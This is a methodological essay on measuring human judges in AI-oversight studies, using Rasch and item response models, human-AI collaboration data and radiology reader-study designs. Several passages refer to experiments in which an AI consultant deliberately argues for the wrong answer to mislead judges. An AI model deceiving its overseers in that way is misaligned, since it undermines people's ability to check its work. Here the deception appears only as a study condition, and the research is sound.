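When each judge does only one session, no judge can dominate the result. Each of Liu and colleagues' judges contributed 0.3% of the verdicts, and the design effect for judges is exactly 1. Practice during the scored sessions can't distort a comparison either, because all the judges in a study are at the same stage. Carro and colleagues' judges were in their first session. Liu and colleagues' judges were effectively in their second, because they had all done the same short practice debate, which ended with the right answer and an explanation.

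Such a study can estimate how accurate newcomers are on average, and whether accuracy differs between groups defined beforehand, such as people with true beliefs and people with false ones. It can also compare protocols if it assigns judges to them at random. This comparison is less precise than one in which each judge serves under both protocols, because differences in judges' general skill don't cancel out.

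This design can't estimate how much individual judges differ in lasting skill. For example, it can't distinguish a panel whose judges are all right 70% of the time from one in which half are right 90% of the time and the other half 50%.

| | Equal judges | Unequal judges |
|---|---|---|
| One session: right | 70% | 70% |
| Two sessions: both right | 49% | 53% |
| Two sessions: one right | 42% | 34% |
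| Two sessions: both wrong | 9% | 13% |

If each judge does only one session, the two panels look identical, however many judges they contain. A second session per judge makes it possible to tell them apart, because good judges tend to be right both times and poor ones wrong both times. The correlation between sessions would be zero in the first panel and 0.19 in the second, and a study with 369 judges would very probably detect a correlation of 0.19. If judges differed as little as the New York model estimates for human debate, the correlation would be only 0.024, and the same study would almost certainly miss it.

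The practice debate in Liu and colleagues' study could almost have served as that second session. Everyone judged it, so their answers would have allowed a comparison of judges on the same question, but the researchers did not record them as outcomes. The practice debate was shorter than the main one, and the feedback after it might have changed how people judged the main debate. Saving the answers would still have given a rough first measure of whether some people were consistently better, without extra sessions. Estimating any one person's ability requires a model of question difficulty and far more than two sessions.

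Studies of newcomers also can't show how veterans would perform. By the earlier threshold of 20 completed sessions, the two one-session studies had no veterans, and the average debate judge in the COVID-19 study finished with about 15. Comparing across studies doesn't fill this gap. Debate accuracy was higher in studies with more experienced judges, at 58% for Carro and colleagues' first-time judges, 70% for the COVID-19 judges and 88% for the panel that had completed about 160 sessions before its test. But the most experienced judges also had verified quotations from the story, which alone could account for much of the difference.

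## Item response models: separating a judge's ability from the difficulty of the questions

Judges in the same study are also harder to compare when their questions differ in difficulty. Suppose two judges each complete 20 debates and get 15 right. The first judge had 15 easy questions and 5 hard ones, and the second had 5 easy and 15 hard. Both scored 75%, but the second judge did better because the questions were harder. Exam boards face the same problem when candidates sit different papers, and psychologists developed item response models to deal with it. These models estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time.

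### The Rasch model

The simplest item response model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, has one parameter per question:

P(right) = logistic(ability − difficulty)

In this model, the log-odds of a right answer are the judge's ability minus the question's difficulty. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), converts these log-odds into a probability, so a judge whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

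Suppose the easy questions have a difficulty of −1 and the hard ones +1. The best estimate of a judge's ability is the value at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. For the first judge that value is 0.76, which gives an 85% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 44% chance for each hard one. With 15 easy questions and 5 hard ones, the expected number of right answers is 15 × 85% + 5 × 44%, or about 15, which matches the judge's actual score.

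| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Right answers | Estimated ability | Chance on an easy question | Chance on a hard question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 15 | 5 | 15 of 20 | 0.76 | 85% | 44% |
| Second judge | 5 | 15 | 15 of 20 | 1.78 | 94% | 69% |

On a question of difficulty 0, the first judge would be right 68% of the time and the second 86%.

Nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so the software estimates them together with the abilities. A question that strong judges get wrong therefore gets a higher difficulty estimate than one that only weak judges get wrong.

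The first judge's 44% on hard questions is below the 50% expected from guessing. Exam boards often add a floor to the model, which is a minimum chance of a correct answer, because a candidate who knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. A floor of 50% would be a mistake in an oversight study, because an expert may be trying to mislead the judge. In the COVID-19 study, mainstream judges were right only 29% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer.

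### Questions that separate judges well or badly

The two-parameter model gives each question a discrimination as well as a difficulty:

P(right) = logistic(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

Discrimination is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. On a hard question with a discrimination of 2, the two judges above would be right 38% and 83% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, they would be right 47% and 60% of the time, so their answers would be much weaker evidence of which judge was better.

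Some questions may have zero or negative discrimination, meaning that better judges are no more likely than worse ones to be marked correct, or are even less likely. This can happen when the official answer is wrong or arguable.

Estimating a second number for each question, in addition to its difficulty, requires many answers per question. The New York study had fewer than two sessions per question in each of its human settings, too few to estimate even the difficulties well. Most oversight studies so far would have to settle for the Rasch model.

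A model can also estimate discrimination for each judge. In *AGORA* (2026), AI judges rate items on a scale, and a judge's discrimination is how strongly its ratings rise with an item's hidden quality. A model like this can estimate quality from the ratings alone, which would be useful where there is no answer key. But judges get higher estimates for agreeing with one another, so a mistake that most judges share looks correct. Choosing a panel by agreement has the same weakness.

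### The Rasch model is a mixed-effects model

The Rasch model looks different from the regressions in earlier sections, but it is one of them:

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

log-odds of a right answer = baseline + judge deviation + question deviation

A judge's ability is the baseline plus her deviation, and a question's difficulty is its deviation with the sign reversed. Researchers can therefore fit a Rasch model with ordinary mixed-effects software and add a protocol effect to compare debate with consultancy on equally hard questions. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) mentions rater severity and task difficulty among the other terms such models can include. The two-parameter model needs more specialised software because it multiplies one unknown by another.

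The New York model has no question term, so it may omit the larger source of variation. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the standard deviation across questions was about three times the standard deviation across participants.

If researchers leave a term out of an item response model, its effect can end up in the ability estimates. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark on which five AI graders mark the answers of other AI models, the graders agreed closely about which models were better, but some were more lenient than others. Without a term for the grader, an AI model's estimated ability could differ by up to 1.10 log-odds depending on which grader had marked its answers, which is more than the difference between the two judges in the table above.

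### Why judges have to share questions

The Rasch model's predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty does not change the predictions. Researchers therefore have to choose the zero point. In *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), which compares people and AI systems on quiz questions, Gor, Daumé and colleagues set the average difficulty to zero.

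If two groups of judges have no questions in common, fixing one zero point does not make their abilities comparable. Adding 1 to the abilities and difficulties in only one group would leave every prediction unchanged. If the first group scored higher, its judges may be better or its questions may be easier, and the answers fit both explanations equally well.

Shared questions solve this. When judges A and B both answer a question, each one's odds of being right depend on the same difficulty, and it cancels out when one is divided by the other:

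chance that only A is right ÷ chance that only B is right = e^(A's ability − B's ability)

To compare the two judges, a researcher only needs to count the shared questions that one judge got right and the other got wrong. Questions that both got right, or both got wrong, do not affect the comparison. If only A was right on 8 questions and only B was right on 4, the estimated difference in ability is ln(8/4), or 0.69. Its standard error is √(1/8 + 1/4), or 0.61, so those 12 questions are weak evidence that A is better.

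Two judges with no questions in common can also be compared through other judges. If A and C each share some questions with B, the difference between A and C is the A–B difference plus the B–C difference. The errors in these differences accumulate, so if each has a standard error of 0.61, the standard error for A against C is 0.87.

The studies differ greatly in how well shared questions link their judges. In the persuasive-debater study, nearly all 21 judges answered each of the 47 test questions. Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story, so that information would not leak between sessions, and spread the work over many questions. Their 154 human debates covered about 106 questions, so only about 48 sessions repeated a question someone else had judged in that setting, and those repeats have to link as many as 19 people. In a study with one scored session per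 judge, no judge links one question to another.

Mixed-effects software will produce estimates even for judges who aren't linked by any chain of shared questions, because the model treats all the questions as drawn from one population, so that any two sets have the same expected difficulty. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.85, the average difficulty of 18 random questions will typically differ from the pool's average by about 0.20 (0.85 / √18). That difference matters, but it is small compared with the chance variation in 18 right-or-wrong answers. Differences in difficulty are a much bigger problem when judges choose their own questions, or when researchers move on to harder ones as the panel gains experience.

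A team running several studies could keep a set of saved debates whose difficulty it has already estimated and give some of them to every new judge. *GIM* uses a shared set of questions this way for AI models. If any one of its five graders marks a new model's answers alone, the model's estimated ability is, on average, within about 0.13 log-odds of the full panel's estimate.

### Ability alone and ability with an AI

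Judges in an oversight study answer with help, so a Rasch model estimates their ability with that kind of help. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) tested whether this is the same as the ability to answer alone. They used data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, some on their own and some while chatting with either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

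A minimal item response model for such data gives each person two abilities:

answering alone: log-odds of a right answer = θ − difficulty

answering with an AI: log-odds of a right answer = κ + effect of the AI model − difficulty

Here θ is the person's solo ability and κ is their collaborative ability. Both lines include the question's difficulty, so easier questions in the AI condition would not be mistaken for a benefit of the AI.

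After adjusting for question difficulty and ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points and Llama raised it by 23. Northeastern University's article on the research, *Want to get better at using AI?*, reports that people alone got about 56% of the answers right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. A gain of 23 points would put people with Llama at about 79%, far above what either scored alone.

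For GPT-4o, the comparison with the model alone is less clear. The data seem to come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which used the same two AI models and the same subjects. *ChatBench* found that a model's accuracy on its own depends heavily on how researchers pose the questions. GPT-4o scored 48% in high-school maths on a public leaderboard that allows only single-letter answers. When Chang and colleagues let it write freely, it was significantly more accurate in maths than the people using it. People clearly did better with GPT-4o than without it, but in maths they would have done better still by copying its answers.

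#### The design behind the data

In ChatBench, each participant received a batch of 12 questions and answered 3 alone, then 9 with the AI. Half of the participants also had to try each of the 9 alone before opening the chat. The researchers randomly assigned questions to the two phases, so neither phase had systematically harder questions.

However, the order of the phases was fixed, so everyone had already answered three questions when the AI became available, and the second group was attempting each question for the second time. Some of the gain may have come from practice or from thinking again. Three questions are not much practice, so this probably explains only a small part of gains of 23 and 29 points.

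The 396 questions formed 33 batches, and participants with different batches had no questions in common. Comparing their abilities therefore relies on the random assignment of people to batches.

#### How different the two abilities are

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report a test of whether the abilities θ and κ differ. The test uses the expected log predictive density, which measures how well a model predicts answers it has not seen. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to those answers. Allowing two distinct abilities improved this sum by 50.9, about five times the standard error of 10.2, which is strong evidence that the abilities are not identical.

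If each person gave 12 answers, the improvement of 50.9 is a total over about 8,000 answers. It raises the probability that the model gave to a typical answer by only about 0.6%, so it is not evidence of a large difference between the two abilities. The abilities can also be distinct but correlated. Riedl told Northeastern University that "high-skilled people remain high-skilled with AI", although the less skilled gained more.

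Part of κ seems to be theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else knows and thinks. Theory of mind predicted how well people did with the AI but not how well they did alone. Some participants typed "Help me answer this question" without including the question, while others described what they did and didn't understand and got better explanations. Riedl and Rosas report that people with no measured theory of mind gained nothing from the AI, but the interval around that estimate runs from −0.84 to 0.70 log-odds, so it is also consistent with a sizeable gain.

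### What carries over to judges

This finding suggests that researchers should not choose judges by how well they answer questions unaided. In many oversight studies that test would be useless anyway, because the researchers pick questions that the judges can't answer. The judges in the New York study nearly always started close to 50–50, so their first answers could not have shown who would be good at judging debates. Trial sessions under the study's protocol are a better test. The New York estimates suggest that these sessions should also use the same kind of expert as the study, since judges' skill in human debates poorly predicted their skill with an AI consultant.

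The sizes of the gains do not carry over to studies where the AI is dishonest, because GPT-4o and Llama were trying to help. A person who copied every answer from GPT-4o would have scored about 71% in Riedl and Weidmann's data, while a judge who believed every consultant in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* would have scored about 50%. A high κ may therefore partly reflect a readiness to trust the AI, which is harmful when the AI is dishonest.

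People differ in how reliable they expect an AI to be, and those expectations are often too high. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions and guess how many another person or an AI had got right. Participants who received no feedback rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, and another person 0.8 points above. Those who saw the true scores adjusted within four to six sets. But even after 16 sets they rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than a person, although the researchers had matched the two for accuracy. A judge's results in the first few consultancies may therefore reflect these expectations as much as skill at weighing arguments.

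Riedl and Rosas report a result from Riedl and Weidmann's data that is more encouraging for oversight. People improved by about 0.80 log-odds, enough to take someone from 50% to 69%, even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. If the AI really couldn't produce right answers to those questions, people can't have improved by copying them. But GPT-4o's maths score depended a lot on the answer format, so it may have been able to answer some of those questions in a conversation.

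### How little a few sessions reveal about one judge

With 667 people, Riedl and Weidmann could show that two abilities differ across a population, but three solo answers say almost nothing about any one person's θ. If the difficulties are known, the standard error of an ability estimated from *n* answers is roughly:

standard error = 1 / √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the person's chance of answering correctly. With three answers and 56% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.2 log-odds, so someone who looks average could easily have a true accuracy of 30% or 80%.

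Oversight studies have the same problem with judges. In the New York study, the typical judge was right in 86% of human debates, and the standard deviation between judges was about 0.45. The table shows how precisely different numbers of sessions would measure a judge with that accuracy.

| Sessions | Standard error (log-odds) | Rough 95% range for true accuracy | Share of the variance in judges' estimates that is skill |
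|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 51% to 97% | 19% |
| 18 | 0.68 | 62% to 96% | 30% |
| 42 | 0.45 | 72% to 94% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.29 | 78% to 91% | 71% |
| 160 | 0.23 | 80% to 91% | 79% |

The top two New York judges averaged 18 human debates each. With that many sessions, the standard error of a judge's estimated ability is 0.68, well above the 0.45 by which judges' true abilities seem to differ, so a ranking of the panel would mostly reflect luck. The standard error falls to 0.45 at about 42 sessions per judge, and even then half of the variation in the ranking is luck. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they ignore uncertainty in the questions' difficulties.

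The values in the last column depend on how much judges differ. In AI consultancy, the New York model's estimate of the standard deviation is 1.73, though this is very uncertain. With a spread that large, a researcher could learn much more from a handful of sessions about which judges were good.

Gor and colleagues had the same shortage of data with quiz players. Most had answered only a few dozen questions, and just five had answered more than 1,500. To avoid relying on those five, the researchers combined players of similar skill into artificial players with many more answers each, settling disagreements by majority vote. This suited their aim of comparing people in general with AI systems. In an oversight study, it would hide the differences between judges, and majority voting would make each combined judge more accurate than its members.

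### Shrinking estimates towards the average

A judge who gets 18 out of 18 right has a raw accuracy of 100% and infinite log-odds, but nobody would expect her never to make a mistake. Mixed-effects models handle this by combining each judge's record with what the rest of the panel shows about judges in general. The resulting estimate lies between the judge's own record and the average, and statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage:

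estimate = average + weight × (judge's own log-odds − average)

weight = variance between judges / (variance between judges + squared standard error)

The weight, shown in the last column of the previous table, is 0.30 after 18 sessions, so the estimate moves only 30% of the way from the average to the judge's own result. After 160 sessions, it moves 79% of the way.

The formula doesn't work for perfect records, so the next table combines each record directly with a bell curve of judges' abilities, using New York's average of 1.8 and variance of 0.2.

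| Record | Raw accuracy | Most likely true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 87% |
| 18 of 18 | 100% | 90% |
| 40 of 40 | 100% | 92% |
| 13 of 18 | 72% | 81% |
| 29 of 40 | 73% | 79% |

The judges who scored 18 of 18 and 13 of 18 are 28 percentage points apart on the leaderboard, but the best estimate of the real gap is about 9 points. A team that paid much more for the first judge would probably gain less than it expected.

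Shrinkage reduces the average error across the panel, but it underrates a judge who really is exceptional. It also makes judges look more alike than they are. With 18 sessions each, the spread of the shrunken estimates would be only about 0.25, compared with a true spread of 0.45. Researchers who want to report how much judges differ should therefore use the variance that the model estimates, not the spread of the shrunken estimates.

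The average towards which the model pulls ability estimates also matters. New York's panel included 12 competitive debaters and 7 other people. If the debaters were better judges, a model with a single average would pull both groups' estimates towards a value that described neither group. A fixed effect for debating background would give each group its own average. Judges who improve with practice pose a similar problem, because a single ability per person averages over their early and late sessions.

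*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated AI benchmarks under 18,000 conditions to test how four methods of fitting item response models perform when the usual assumptions fail. Some classical methods became too slow for large benchmarks, while the faster methods could give unreliable rankings when there were few respondents or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Oversight datasets are small enough for the classical methods to handle, but a panel of 19 people with an unknown mix of backgrounds has both of the other problems.

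### What a single ability leaves out

In consultancy, two judges can have the same accuracy for different reasons. Education researchers have long separated a marker's severity from the marker's ability to tell good work from bad, and *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) describes models with a parameter for each. A consultancy version could predict whether the judge accepts the consultant's answer:

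honest consultant: log-odds of accepting = trust + detection

dishonest consultant: log-odds of accepting = trust − detection

| | Right with honest consultants | Right with dishonest consultants | Trust | Detection | Accuracy if half are honest | Accuracy if 90% are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 90% | 50% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 70% | 86% |
| Second judge | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |

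A Rasch model fitted to an ordinary consultancy study, where half the consultants are honest, would give these judges the same ability estimate. The first judge is better at detecting dishonesty but starts out more trusting. She would be the better choice if most AI experts were honest and the worse choice if most were not. Researchers can fit a model that separates these two traits only if they record which side the consultant argued for in each session.

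The Rasch model also assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for every judge. Gor and colleagues relaxed this assumption by giving each person several skills and each question weights for how much each skill matters. Five skills best described their 155 people and roughly 70 AI systems.

Judging might involve at least two skills, such as weighing the evidence on the page and noticing what is missing from it. Suppose one judge has an ability of 2.5 at weighing evidence and 0.5 at noticing omissions, while another has 1.0 and 2.0. If debates depended 80% on the first skill and consultancies 80% on the second, then at average difficulty the first judge would be right in 89% of debates and 71% of consultancies, and the second in 77% and 86%. Which judge is better would depend on the setting. The judge-by-setting deviations in the New York model allow for such reversals but do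 not identify the skills behind them.

Adding more abilities to a model is not always worthwhile. When Riedl and Weidmann let the effect of difficulty vary from person to person, the model's predictions got slightly worse (by 1.7, on the same scale where separating θ from κ had improved them by 50.9). People's gains on questions the AI could solve also correlated at 0.80 with their gains on questions it couldn't. One collaborative ability therefore seems to have been enough for people with a helpful AI. We don't yet know whether one would be enough with dishonest experts, but the New York results suggest it would not.

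#### Two debates on the same question

Every candidate in an exam reads the same words, so each question has a well-defined difficulty. In Khan and colleagues' study, however, every session had a new transcript, so a Rasch model would assign a question the same difficulty whether the debate about it was clear or poor.

If a model ignores differences in difficulty between transcripts on the same question, judges will look more alike on the log-odds scale than they are. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.85, a true difference of 1.0 between two judges will appear as about 0.89. Each judge's record will also be noisier, because some judges will happen to get harder transcripts. Giving several judges the same saved transcript would fix both problems, but only in static protocols, because judges who can ask questions create a different session each time.

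A question's difficulty can also depend on the protocol. A question that a single quotation settles may be easy in a debate, where the honest side will find the quotation, but hard with a dishonest consultant who leaves it out. A model with one difficulty per question would miss this difference, but adding a question-by-protocol deviation allows for it. For consultancies, the side that the consultant argues should count as part of the question.

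#### Judges near the ceiling

Judges who are nearly always right are the hardest to rank. Reducing the standard error of a judge's estimated ability to 0.45, the New York spread, takes 20 sessions if the judge is right half the time, 42 if the judge is right 86% of the time and about 105 if the judge is right 95% of the time. Distinguishing a judge with 95% accuracy from one with 97% by two standard errors would take roughly 770 sessions each. In the coding pilots, five judges got 19 of 20 consultancies right, so the results could not have shown which judge was best.

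Harder questions would separate strong judges sooner, as long as the official answers are right. Extra sessions and better judges don't make up for wrong official answers. A judge who found the truth every time would still lose marks on those questions, and would rank below a judge who happened to make the same mistakes as the official answers.

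## Radiology reader studies: a field that already treats readers as a source of variation

Judges are easiest to compare when they have all answered the same questions, and radiology has a standard study design that ensures this. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists, called readers, interpret the same scans under two conditions, such as with and without AI help. The design is fully crossed if every reader interprets every scan under both conditions.

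Readers usually rate how likely each patient is to have the disease. The most common measure of their accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

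A hospital that buys an AI tool wants to know how well its own radiologists will do with its future patients, and probably none of those radiologists or patients took part in the study. Researchers therefore usually treat both readers and cases as samples from larger populations, as a mixed-effects model does with judges and questions.

### What goes into the standard error

The most widely used analyses are the Obuchowski–Rockette and Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz methods. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain both with data from a comparison of two ways of producing MRI scans. Five radiologists read scans of 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear in the aorta.

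The Obuchowski–Rockette model first calculates one AUC for each reader in each condition, then splits it up:

reader's AUC = average + condition effect + reader deviation + reader-by-condition deviation + error

The error comes from which cases the study happened to include and from readers' inconsistency. Everyone reads the same cases, so an unusually easy set raises all the AUCs together and the errors are correlated. The model describes this correlation with three covariances, which measure how much two errors vary together.

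| Component | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reader-by-condition variance | How much readers differ in which condition suits them | 0.00020 |
| Error variance | Luck of the cases and readers' inconsistency | 0.00080 |
| Covariance 1 | Errors of the same reader in different conditions | 0.00035 |
| Covariance 2 | Errors of different readers in the same condition | 0.00034 |
| Covariance 3 | Errors of different readers in different conditions | 0.00024 |

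The model also has a variance for readers' general skill, but that cancels when the researcher subtracts one condition from the other. With *r* readers, the variance of the difference between the two average AUCs is:

(2/*r*) × [reader-by-condition variance + error variance − covariance 1 + (*r* − 1) × (covariance 2 − covariance 3)]

Covariance 1 reduces the total because a reader who gets an easy set of cases gets it in both conditions. The last term is the luck in case selection that affects all readers but only in one condition, for example if the sample happens to include tears that one type of scan shows badly.

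For the five radiologists, the formula gives a standard error of 0.021. The difference between the conditions was 0.044, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.088 (p = 0.0517). Leaving out the reader-by-condition variance lowers the standard error to 0.019 and the p-value to about 0.02. That smaller p-value is valid for a claim about these five people reading new scans, but not about radiologists in general.

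The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method is a special case of the Obuchowski–Rockette method. In a fully crossed study, the two give the same result if they calculate AUC the same way and the Obuchowski–Rockette analysis estimates the covariances with a jackknife that leaves out one case, rather than one judge, at a time.

### When more cases stop helping

Hillis and Schartz assume that the error variance and covariances shrink in proportion as the number of cases grows, while the reader-by-condition variance stays the same. Using their estimates and writing *c* for the number of cases, the formula becomes:

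variance of the difference = 0.00040/*r* + 0.024/*c* + 0.080/(*r* × *c*)

Extra cases do nothing to the first term. The table shows the resulting standard errors.

| Readers | 114 cases | 500 cases | 2,000 cases | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

Suppose a team has three readers and 500 cases. Giving each reader another 1,500 cases adds 4,500 readings per condition and lowers the standard error from 0.015 to 0.013. Recruiting seven more readers for the original 500 cases adds only 3,500 readings per condition and lowers it to 0.010, a level that three readers could not reach with any number of cases.

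A small panel also gives researchers only a few people from whom to estimate how much readers vary. With three readers and unlimited cases, a difference must be at least 4.3 standard errors to reach significance, compared with about 2 in a study with many readers. Hillis and Schartz calculated how many cases a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05. Three readers would not be enough even with 2,000 cases, and by the same formulas their chance would be only about 62% with unlimited cases. Five readers would need 213 cases, six 170 and eight 134.

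The number also depends on what the researchers want to claim. For five readers, it is:

| Treated as samples | The result applies to | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Readers and cases | New readers with new cases | 213 |
| Cases only | These five readers with new cases | 126 |
| Readers only | New readers with these cases | 166 |

Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for claims about readers in general. Researchers with fewer should treat the readers as fixed and claim a result only for them. Either way, researchers should say which population the result applies to and why. Hillis and Schartz complain that papers too often leave this out.

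Crossing reduces the number of readers and readings a study needs. For the same 80% chance, a study with eight readers who each work in both conditions needs 134 cases and 2,144 readings. If each reader works in only one condition, the study needs 20 readers, 135 cases and 2,700 readings.

### What the US regulator asks about readers

The US Food and Drug Administration reviews software that marks possible abnormalities on scans before manufacturers can sell it. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for testing such software with radiologists, recommends multi-reader multi-case studies and notes that full crossing gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. The recommendations are not binding, but manufacturers of some of these devices must by law show that the device improves readers' performance.

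Under the guidance, manufacturers should justify the number of readers on both statistical and clinical grounds, though there is no set minimum. They should also report the readers' qualifications and experience and describe their training, which should cover the device, the study procedure and any unfamiliar rating scale. Practice cases should not come from the test set. Confidence intervals should allow for variation between readers as well as between cases.

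Readers should represent the clinicians who will use the device. The agency warns that results from a few readers with similar training, such as colleagues from one clinic, may not apply more widely. By that standard, the New York debate study would need a justification for its choice of judges, most of whom came from one university's debate team.

The agency also recommends randomising readers, cases and conditions, for example with Latin squares. Readers who see a case twice should normally wait at least four weeks between readings. If a manufacturer reuses test cases in a later study, it should recruit new readers.

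In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt several kinds of radiology software from review before sale, partly because device performance varies, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Whether experience predicts who benefits from AI

If experienced readers gained less from AI help, a study's result would depend on how many of them it recruited. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, with 140 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 possible findings on chest X-rays. Of the radiologists, 107 each read 30 cases with AI help and 30 different cases without it. The other 33 each read 60 cases four times, with and without AI help and with and without the patient's history, in four sessions at least two weeks apart.

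The radiologists gave each finding a probability from 0 to 100. Their error was the distance from the average probability given by five specialists. The effect of AI help on individual radiologists' average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase. Without AI, their errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance, based on whether they had more than six years of experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging, and whether they had used AI tools before. None of the three predicted the overall benefit, alone or together. The half of the radiologists with the higher predicted gains from the combined model improved by 0.07 points, and the other half by 0.09. When the radiologists were split by their actual gains, the two halves differed by 0.83 points. The margin of error on each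 predicted half was about 0.3, so the study could have missed a modest effect of experience, but experience did not explain most of the variation.

#### A false link between weakness and benefit

Less accurate radiologists did not consistently gain more either. Yu and colleagues would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had measured skill and benefit on the same cases. Suppose a reader's true accuracy is 70% without AI and 80% with it, but by bad luck she scores 60% without it. She then looks less accurate than she is, and her gain from AI looks like 20 points instead of 10.

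To avoid this, the researchers measured the benefit on one case and the reader's unaided skill on all her other cases. The link between skill and benefit was then not statistically significant. When they didn't separate the cases this way, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add 0.36 points of benefit (p < 0.001). An oversight study that used the same sessions to identify weak judges and to measure their improvement would produce the same spurious link.

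Radiologists who made smaller errors alone usually also made smaller errors with AI. A team choosing readers cares about their final accuracy, so unaided skill would still be useful even if it does little to predict who gains most from AI.

The effect of the AI's help also depended on its accuracy. Help reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, but increased their error by 17 points in the rare cases when it was more than 80 points off.

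#### Later evidence on skill

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalyses a larger version of the same dataset, with 227 radiologists, and qualifies Yu and colleagues' conclusion about skill. Martin converted each probability into a yes-or-no diagnosis and again measured skill on other cases. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it.

Radiologists with lower unaided accuracy tended to gain more from AI, but the association was weak (p = 0.052). It became clearer when Martin also accounted for calibration, here meaning how close a radiologist's average confidence was to their accuracy. Among equally well calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more (p = 0.005). Better calibration was also associated with a larger gain, of 0.49 points per standard deviation among equally accurate radiologists (p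 = 0.026).

The accuracy finding is more robust than the calibration finding. Some of the added radiologists always saw the AI's prediction on their second look at a case, so their improvement may partly reflect having looked twice. Without that group, the accuracy result is still significant (p = 0.026) but the calibration result is not (p = 0.13). Two other ways of scoring calibration also give no significant result. In a subsample of 140 radiologists that may match Yu and colleagues' sample, neither association is significant.

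Martin did not test years of experience, so the earlier finding about experience still stands for this dataset. But the analysis shows that a judge's skill and confidence can each be related to how much the judge benefits from help, in ways that a test of one trait alone would miss.

#### Later evidence on professional experience

A mammography study from Singapore appears to contradict Yu and colleagues. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists read the same 500 mammograms without AI and then with it.

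| Readers | Number | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior residents | 9 | 75.8% | 78.9% | 3.1 points | 0.005 |
| Senior residents | 4 | 76.1% | 80.4% | 4.3 points | 0.002 |
| Consultants | 4 | 82.3% | 83.9% | 1.6 points | 0.24 |

The gain was significant for the residents, who were still in training, but not for the consultants. This does not show that the residents gained more. A rough test using the published figures compared the gains of each resident group with those of the consultants, and gave p-values of about 0.15 for senior residents and 0.36 for junior residents. When Goh and colleagues analysed AUC with the Obuchowski–Rockette method, even the residents' gains were not significant (p = 0.38 for juniors and 0.13 for seniors).

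The order of the sessions is another problem. Everyone read the mammograms without AI first, and again with AI a month later. By then, each radiologist had practised on 500 mammograms, and residents probably had more to learn from this than consultants did. Part of the residents' gain could therefore come from practice. Residents also had more room to benefit from this tool, whose AUC of 0.93 was well above theirs and only slightly above the consultants' 0.90.

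Reviews of similar studies also have trouble with small groups. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found signs in several papers that less experienced readers benefited more, but many of the experience groups contained a single reader. For lung nodules, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* reports detection gains of 17.4 percentage points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones, but warns against comparing them. The senior figure comes from one study, and the definition of "junior" varies. A radiologist with five years of experience would be senior in the study behind that figure, in the medium group in the cancer review, and in the less experienced half in Yu and colleagues' analysis.

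Together, these studies give no good reason to expect years in the profession to predict who benefits from AI. Less experienced readers may well gain more from some tools, but the studies that suggest this have too few readers in each group to measure the difference.

### What carries over to oversight studies

The main lesson about sample size also applies to oversight studies, which may need even more judges than radiology studies need readers. The MRI estimates imply that the difference between conditions had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across readers. In the New York model, the gap between human debate and human consultancy had a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points across judges, or 0.10. The two figures are on comparable scales because AUC and accuracy on two-answer questions both run from 0.5 for guessing to 1. With three judges who varied this much, the standard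 error of the gap would be at least about 6 points, however many sessions they completed. The New York estimate is imprecise, but even with half that variation, three judges would be too few to measure a 10-point gap well.

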